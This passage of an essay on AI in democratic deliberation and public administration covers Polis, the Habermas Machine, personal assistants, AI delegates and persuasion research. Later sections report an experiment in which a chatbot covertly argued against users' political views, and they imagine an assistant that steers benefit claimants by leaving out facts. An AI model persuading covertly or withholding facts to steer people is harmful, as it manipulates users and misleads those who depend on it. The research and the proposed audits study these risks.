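In 2023 the researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not change. The participants heard no expert evidence, which is normally a large part of an assembly. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements had caused the shifts. But any government would be interested in a tool that could move opinion by 12 points in one short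 session, so outsiders should check for a slant each time a government uses it.

Much of the later debate concerns what the result means. MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a reply by the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suggest that people may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood the choices behind it, such as how it ranks statements. A critique in Communications of the ACM points out that the study didn't measure whether participants came to understand or respect their opponents. They may only have found wording everyone could accept.

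Others object to the goal. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine overemphasises agreement and reduces people to supplying and rating opinions. An AI even drafted the questions, and the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes the philosopher Volpe's further argument that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) is more favourable and credits the rounds of criticism with encouraging people to go beyond their initial opinions, although it too calls this a very controlled form of deliberation.

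Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement that records their disagreement fairly. That is a good answer for informing a legislature, but it is less helpful to a benefits agency that has to set a threshold for refusing claims. Everyone might endorse "the system should be accurate and fair", but the agency would still not know how many wrongful refusals to accept.

There is still little evidence from outside the original team. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a randomised experiment with about 400 Finnish students in spring 2026. The experiment separately varied whether AI helped the students learn about the topic and whether it helped combine their views, so it can distinguish between two kinds of help that people often discuss together.

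### What governments and parties did with the answers

Taiwan is the usual example of success. Its government used Polis in the 2010s when deciding how to regulate Uber. In March 2024 its digital ministry invited randomly chosen people to an online assembly about fraudulent advertisements, many of which used fake videos of celebrities, and about 450 took part. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that makes large platforms verify their advertisers. The assembly supported measures of this kind, but scams had already angered many people, so Taiwan might well have passed a similar law anyway.

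In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county used Polis to say what they wanted from a 25-year plan for the area. They cast over a million votes. The results were not legally binding, and officials could choose which ideas to use.

In Japan, the engineer Takahiro Anno founded a party, Team Mirai, in May 2025 and won a seat in the upper house that July. The party invites the public to propose changes to its manifesto, uses AI to help people write the proposals, and decides which ones to accept. Team Mirai needs the votes of much larger parties to change the law.

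Other governments have set up their own versions of Polis. Gelauff lists Britain's Department for Education and a state recovery project in Hawaii as recent examples. But adopting the tool doesn't commit a government to acting on what participants say. A minister can praise the thousands who took part and still do what the department had already planned.

### Participation without power

The main criticism of these methods is that a consultation may give an agency better information about what people want without giving people any more power over the agency. Pandey and Saxena go further and argue that the way agencies record participation tends to filter out the views that would most constrain those agencies, which they call the "legibility trap".

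The idea comes from the political scientist James Scott, who described how states simplify people's lives into standard categories so that officials can administer them. An agency that has to prove it consulted the public will count meetings and sort comments by theme. A worry about data security fits into such a record, and the agency can respond by improving its security, but an objection to building the system at all doesn't fit, because the agency designed the record for comments on how to build it. This can happen even if every official is sincere, so training staff to run better workshops won't prevent it.

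Laws can have the same weakness. After losing the 2020 vote on facial recognition, campaigners in Detroit won an ordinance in 2021 that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city uses new surveillance technology. But the police can go ahead without approval in "exigent circumstances", and they decide what those are. The organiser Tawana Petty said she was "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena think that repeatedly asking people to testify and never answering them is itself harmful, because it wears down their capacity to act politically.

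Pandey and Saxena's evidence is 22 documents about three American cases, which can show what officials wrote down but not everything that influenced them. They say their argument fails if even one well-designed process has given a community real control over a public AI system without any outside legal authority. The kidney consultations come fairly close, since patients' objections changed what the formula gave weight to. But federal rules required the transplant network to seek public comment on its policies, so this case may support their argument instead. A weakness in their account is that they also treat failures in Oakland, their best case, as the trap reappearing elsewhere, which makes it hard to say what escaping it completely would look like.

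In their view, Oakland did better than Detroit for four reasons. The city council already had the legal power to refuse when a particular proposal came up. The commission that advises the council is independent of the police. The city has to determine that a technology's benefits outweigh its costs, so residents don't have to prove that it is harmful. And the police must report on its use every year. Even so, a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to give the commission documents it had asked for. The commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff, and a review body with so few resources can make little use of its legal power.

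Governments could give citizens more power by making public votes binding, but voters may not choose what campaigners for participation expect. In March 2024, San Franciscans approved a measure that lets the police try new surveillance technology for a year before they need a policy approved by the city's elected supervisors. People who value participation have to accept that result, at least if the voters understood the measure. A majority may also vote for a system whose errors harm other people, such as benefit claimants.

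A veto for the people affected would deal with that problem. If a panel of claimants could block a new rule about payslips, the agency would have to find out about farms that don't issue them. But the panel could also block a fair rule against fraud. As a compromise, the panel could suspend a rule until the legislature holds a public vote on it. Taxpayers would keep the final say, but their representatives would have to defend the rule.

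The weakest remedy is to require officials to respond publicly. Since 2019, the German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent system of citizens' assemblies, and its parliament has to discuss their recommendations and give reasons if it rejects them. Under such a rule, Detroit's council could still have extended the contract, but it would have had to answer Petty's point that mostly white cities were banning the technology. The rule would give citizens little power, but it would address the complaint that nobody answered her and give voters something to judge the council by.

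### Who checks the summary

Tools like Polis are themselves algocratic in Danaher's sense, because they organise the information behind a decision. Citizens who use Polis to decide what an audit model may do are therefore using one algorithm to govern another. Although Polis can't fine anyone, its results can determine what a council believes the public wants.

The organiser also has a good deal of influence over which statements are considered. Across most of the consultations Gelauff studied, organisers rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted. Polis doesn't tell participants whether the organiser accepted their statement. An agency could fall into the legibility trap just by rejecting "do not build this system" as off topic.

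Polis is designed to favour statements that people agree with when it picks what to show next. Suppose ten people have voted on each of two statements that separate the groups equally well. If all ten agreed with one and all ten disagreed with the other, Polis gives the popular statement 121 times as much weight. A bug switched this weighting off from March 2025 to July 2026, so two otherwise identical consultations could have shown people different statements depending on the date. Gelauff could establish this because anyone can read Polis's code.

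People also vote on only some of the statements. In consultations that stayed open to new statements, the typical participant voted on about 15% of those available. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a common solution, estimating the missing votes from the ones people cast. The estimates may be quite accurate on average, but a person could be counted as supporting a statement she has never read. The Habermas Machine similarly predicts people's rankings, and AI agents that speak for one person would take this further.

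Summaries in prose are harder to check than votes. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions about ten questions and found that they systematically under-represented minority views. The Habermas Machine gave minorities extra weight, but its participants were in groups small enough for each person to notice if their view was missing, and they could criticise a draft and see a new one. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that with 1,000 participants it is already difficult to tell whether a summary includes opinions that nobody expressed.

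One proposal is to summarise in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. A machine would combine these statements ten at a time, then combine the ten results. People could inspect the statements at every stage, and each table could easily check its own.

This makes invented opinions easier to catch, but it could leave out the views of small minorities. Suppose 10% of the residents are seasonal workers who object to the payslip rule. If the organisers fill the tables at random, about three-quarters of the tables will have at most one seasonal worker. If those tables leave out objections raised by only one person, most of the statements used for the final summary will not mention this objection, although 100 people hold it. The organisers could reduce this risk by attaching every unresolved objection to the table's statement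 and counting how often each one appears.

Participants can check how a tool has represented them if it shows them its predictions of their views and lets them correct any mistakes, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose. Checking the whole result is a job for outsiders, who need the votes, the rejected statements and a record of when the organiser made each decision. If the organiser allows it, Polis publishes much of this but not the timing of the decisions, which is one reason Gelauff couldn't reproduce the groups Polis had reported.

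Gelauff advises organisers to do their own analysis after a consultation closes. It would be safer if their opponents could do one too. If the two analyses rank different statements first, the council can't claim that the public has decided the matter and will have to defend the choice as its own.

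## Personal AI assistants and enhanced citizens

Few residents have the skills to redo a council's analysis of an online consultation. The remedies discussed so far mostly constrain the software or build institutions around it, but people could also become more capable themselves. In 2016, Danaher considered four ways to do this, ranging from wearable cameras to brain implants, and doubted that any would be enough alone.

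### Danaher's four options

Danaher had proposed the biomedical option himself in 2013. He called it "epistemic enhancement", meaning drugs, implants or similar interventions that make people better at acquiring knowledge, including moral knowledge. If everyone had access to them, citizens would depend less on experts. They might also reduce unconscious bias, so that officials could overrule a program without bringing back the prejudices the program had removed.

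By 2016 Danaher no longer thought that enhancing citizens would answer the threat from algorithms. The philosopher Nicholas Agar distinguishes modest enhancement, which takes people to the current limits of human ability or slightly past them, from radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond. A modest enhancement might let a bus driver follow statistics as well as the best statistician alive, but even that statistician can't follow some of these algorithms. The drugs Danaher knew of also had small and poorly understood effects, and the rich might get better ones first. A bus driver with an improved memory would still have to spend her evenings learning how the tax agency's model works.

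Advocates of "sousveillance", or watching from below, such as the engineer Steve Mann, want citizens to record the authorities with cameras and other devices. Someone whom an official treats unfairly could then support her complaint with a recording. Danaher objects that such devices only collect data. A claimant who films a risk score on a caseworker's screen still doesn't know how the software reached it. This objection holds for one claimant with one recording, but seasonal workers whom a program keeps refusing could pool their refusal letters to show the agency a pattern.

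The third option gives everyone software that can process data as well as collect it. Danaher described this as a private AI assistant that would help a person understand the other algorithms affecting her life. His worry that data mining favours whoever controls the data applied here too. He also thought most people couldn't build an assistant and would depend on the experts who could. And he thought chess showed that people who work with a strong program do best when they defer to it.

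The last option is to merge with the machines, by replacing parts of the brain with artificial ones or by copying a mind onto a computer. Danaher calls this fanciful. Even if it worked, it might only preserve the same person with the same limited understanding. To understand the systems that govern them, people might all have to link their minds to those systems. He doubts that separate individuals would survive this, so there might be no individual participation left to protect. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) defends becoming cyborgs at more length, but still concludes that the risks make it less desirable than it first appears.

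Danaher nevertheless thought that some mix of reviewable systems and enhanced people was the most viable answer, because each would make up for the other's main weakness. He counted partnership with machines as a kind of enhancement. A law could restrict governments to systems that the ablest humans can understand, but everybody else would depend on those few unless enhancement brought them up to the same level. Enhancement without the law would not help against a system that no human can follow. He remained pessimistic, since he thought legislators could write the law fairly easily but the enhancement might not arrive in time.

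### The assistant that arrived

Private AI assistants are now in wide use. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. Users don't have to build their own, and a benefit claimant can use much the same kind of model as the agency that refused her.

An assistant mainly helps with one source of opacity, people's lack of technical skill. Maria, whose claim was refused under a points formula because of missing payslips, could ask her assistant what the letter means and how to appeal. But if the agency keeps the formula secret, the assistant can't read it either. It also can't tell her how many other farm workers the agency refused, because only the agency has those records. Danaher's worry about who holds the data is therefore more relevant today than his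 worry about who can build the software.

An assistant may also be able to give the right answer without its user getting it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people using whatever they would normally use at home. This was partly because users left out important details. The models are now old, and medicine isn't benefits law, but a claimant also has to know which facts to mention. Maria would need help with this, but in the Colorado test of unemployment claims, leading AI systems rarely identified when a fact required by law was missing.

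The record on challenging decisions is mixed too. *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance* (Hughes, 2018) mentions a chatbot that had overturned 160,000 parking tickets in London and New York by 2016. Parking tickets suit a simple program because there are only a few standard grounds for challenging them. The chatbot's maker, DoNotPay, later advertised a "robot lawyer". In February 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order that made the company pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming without evidence that its service performed like a real lawyer.

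Newer assistants can attempt much harder cases. NBC News reported in October 2025 that Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, lost an eviction case, used ChatGPT and another AI tool to prepare her appeal, and won. But the researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a list of court cases in which someone relied on material an AI made up. By the end of 2025 it contained hundreds of cases, many involving people without lawyers. Neither White's success nor Charlotin's list shows how often assistants help, since people can win or lose with an assistant's help without making the news or being added to the list.

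Assistants might do the most good by getting more people to appeal. In the earlier example, an agency corrected only 240 of its 10,000 wrongful refusals because so few claimants appealed. If assistants raised the share who appeal from 3% to 15%, and the same proportion of them won, the agency would correct 1,200. That would help 960 more people, but 8,800 wrongful refusals would still stand, so the rule itself would still need to be challenged.

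### Delegates that vote and bargain

An AI delegate votes or negotiates for a person instead of just advising her, as an assistant does. It could give busy people a say in far more decisions than they have time for. But it would have to know what they want, and current methods of predicting this are unreliable for individuals. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real people from their answers to hundreds of questions, then put new questions to both the people and their twins. On average, the correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

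Delegates' mistakes could cancel out in a large vote, but only if they fall evenly on both sides. Suppose 52% of voters support a measure, and delegates misread 15% of the people on each side. Recorded support is then 0.52 × 0.85 + 0.48 × 0.15 = 51.4%, and the measure still passes. If the delegates misread 15% of supporters but only 5% of opponents, recorded support falls to 46.6% and the measure fails. Many voters would probably use delegates built on the same few models, so a shared bias like this is a real risk. Delegates could reduce it by asking voters when unsure, although that uses up the time they were meant to save.

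A different problem is that AI assistants may negotiate bad deals for their users. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had AI agents bargain with one another over consumer goods. Agents built on stronger models got better deals, and some agents overspent their budgets or accepted unreasonable terms. A claimant who uses a free assistant to negotiate a debt repayment with an agency's expensive one could do worse than if she had negotiated herself with a tired official.

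### What happened to the chess teams

Danaher wrote in 2016 that teams of humans and computers were playing the best chess in the world. The people in the top teams weren't the best players. Top-ranked players were too inclined to second-guess the computer, so understanding less about chess could be an advantage. Danaher concluded that partnership with computers might make people more passive.

Harari wrote two years later that human partners "have lost their value". He pointed to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in four hours and then won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish 8, a former computer champion. Neither side had a human partner, so the match showed how quickly programs were improving but didn't test partnership. A 2017 tournament open to both human-computer teams and unaided programs came closer to testing this. A program won, and the best team came third.

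Correspondence chess offers better evidence, because players have days to think about each move and the main international federation lets them use any program. Jon Edwards, in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses. One of those wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses. By about 2023, strong events were regularly ending without a single win. Edwards could still see further than the programs in some positions. In one game of the final, he spent 37 moves advancing a single pawn as part of a long plan, but the rest of the plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let his opponent claim a draw.

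Harari was right in substance, since a skilled human now adds so little to a chess program that the help rarely decides a game. Draws don't prove that the humans add nothing, because the human on the other side may be adding just as much. In an online discussion, *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player says people can still help by comparing several programs and finding mistakes in opening books.

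Harari expected human and AI teams to stay ahead in many other fields for a few more decades, and took chess as a warning of what would come after. The comparison works for tasks with a settled aim, such as finding the legal rule that fits Maria's case. It fails for politics more generally, because the rules of chess set the aim. When a town is choosing whether to spend money on buses or policing, the residents have to decide what they want as well as how to get it. A chess team can still win without its human partner, but without the residents, the decision about buses would have no one's aims to serve.

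This protects citizens from replacement less than it may seem. People often find out what they want by working through the options. Someone may support stricter checks on benefits until she learns how many eligible people they would exclude. If an assistant works through all the options for her and asks only for her goals at the start, it will serve goals she might have changed.

### Whether an assistant can understand for its user

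Danaher considers a reply to his doubts about partnership. According to the "extended mind" thesis of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a person's mind can include things outside her head if they play the right role in her thinking. Danaher's example is his email folder, which he uses so often to recall conversations that it might count as part of his memory. By the same reasoning, an assistant might be part of a citizen's understanding, in which case she would understand the tax agency's model if her assistant did.

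He answers that the thesis is too controversial to rest a political solution on. He thinks that even if it is true, legitimate participation requires conscious understanding of the reasons for a decision. People who multiply two long numbers on a calculator get the right answer without following the steps, and he sees no reason why a more advanced device would be different.

The calculator may be a slightly unfair comparison, because an assistant can at least try to explain its answers and a calculator can't. Maria might use her assistant to learn why payslips matter, and could then answer a tribunal's questions alone. But if she pasted its letter into a form without reading it, she would lack the conscious understanding that Danaher wants. Ownership also matters, because the company that owns an assistant can change it overnight, while Danaher's old emails stay as they are. It would be strange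 for a company to have that power over part of somebody's mind.

Danaher's deeper worry is that people with assistants will become "moral patients", who receive benefits passively instead of acting to shape their own lives. Their lives might go very well, with assistants finding them good jobs and claiming every benefit they were owed, but they would have little part in any of it. *Automation and Utopia* lists this among five threats that automation poses to human flourishing. Danaher's preferred response there is to look for achievement in virtual worlds. That could keep people active in their own lives, but it would not give them a say over the rules for their housing benefit.

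Whether an assistant makes a person passive depends partly on what she would have done without it. If Maria would have thrown the refusal letter away, an assistant that helps her take her case to a tribunal makes her more active. But if she would have organised the other farm workers, an assistant that quietly fixes her own claim may make her more passive, and the others lose an ally.

### Who steers the assistant

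An assistant that people trust with their public affairs could also push them towards what somebody else wants. Two sets of experiments in 2026 seem to have produced conflicting results on how easily this could happen.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well AI persuades people who are already in a conversation about politics. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. People who talked to a debater moved 8.3 points further towards the debater's side than people who had chatted about something neutral. The AI moved people 4.6 points further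 than the debaters did.

Its advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) likewise found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

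Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use without their noticing. They built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, it began arguing covertly against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other users had a normal chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert arguments changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, which was too little to distinguish from chance, though a broader index of three questions showed a very small effect. One open conversation changed support for the payment by 21 points.

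The covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added features to steer people towards economics. Users who probably gave it more chances to raise the subject weren't persuaded more, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a long argument. They also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

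The two sets of results are compatible because AI is very persuasive when people discuss a subject with it, but most people seldom discuss politics with it. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation.

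People are therefore partly protected now because they don't use assistants the way this remedy recommends. Someone who consults an assistant about every ballot and official letter raises the subject herself, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave some of them a rosy picture of it. This moved opinion about five times as far as the covert arguments about a basic income had, and some of the effect remained three weeks later. The topics differed, so the comparison is rough, but a slant had more effect when people had come to talk about the topic.

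An assistant could also steer people without changing their opinions. It might truthfully tell Maria that appeals take months and leave out that most of them succeed. She would still think the payslip rule unfair, but she might not appeal. Neither group of researchers measured this kind of influence, and a government that supplied free assistants to claimants would have a financial reason to use it. In a 2025 exchange, the philosopher Matthieu Queloz doubted that personalising an assistant, or having it reason alongside its user, is enough to stop bad actors from manipulating her. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* is a response to him.

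Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could catch it by regularly sending the same questions and comparing the answers. Auditors of a claimants' assistant could pose as people with strong and weak cases and record whom it encourages to appeal. The auditors would need to imitate many kinds of user, because an assistant with access to a user's history may answer that user differently than it would a stranger.

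### Hughes's case for enhanced citizens

The sociologist James Hughes is much more hopeful. He agrees that individual citizens can't oversee an automated state, but he thinks they never oversaw the old one alone either, and relied on parties, unions and campaign groups. He wants those groups to automate their work as the state automates its own. He calls replacing human government with algorithms "desirable and inevitable", provided people can still investigate, publish, organise and vote. He thinks critics who blame the software for unfair decisions put too little blame on the people and institutions behind it.

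Hughes wants citizens to have tools for monitoring governments and companies, tools for debating and organising, and eventually enhanced minds. Some of his examples already existed in 2018. Kenyans used an app called Ushahidi to report election fraud and violence. Helsinki's council published its decisions in machine-readable form, and an app alerted residents to the ones that mattered to them. Connecting brains to machines would come later, and he thinks only "cyborg citizens" could keep up with a fully automated state. He compares this with literacy and public schooling, which gave ordinary people the knowledge they needed to use the vote.

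Hughes's emphasis on groups answers part of Danaher's case. Maria doesn't have to understand the agency's model if she belongs to a union that can collect 5,000 refusal letters and have an AI search them for patterns. The union can also afford to check what the AI tells it. But the other side can use the same tools. Hughes mentions a firm that uses large datasets to identify the most influential legislators and sells the results to lobbyists, and he suggests that grassroots groups could do the same. They could, but they would usually have less money for it.

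The comparison with literacy is less convincing for assistants than for schools. People who have learned to read can still do so if their bookshop closes, but a union that relies on a company's assistant loses its help if the company raises the price or withdraws the product. By then, its members may have forgotten how to go through the letters themselves. The union would be safer running a model on its own computers and keeping a few members who can still read a benefits decision without it.
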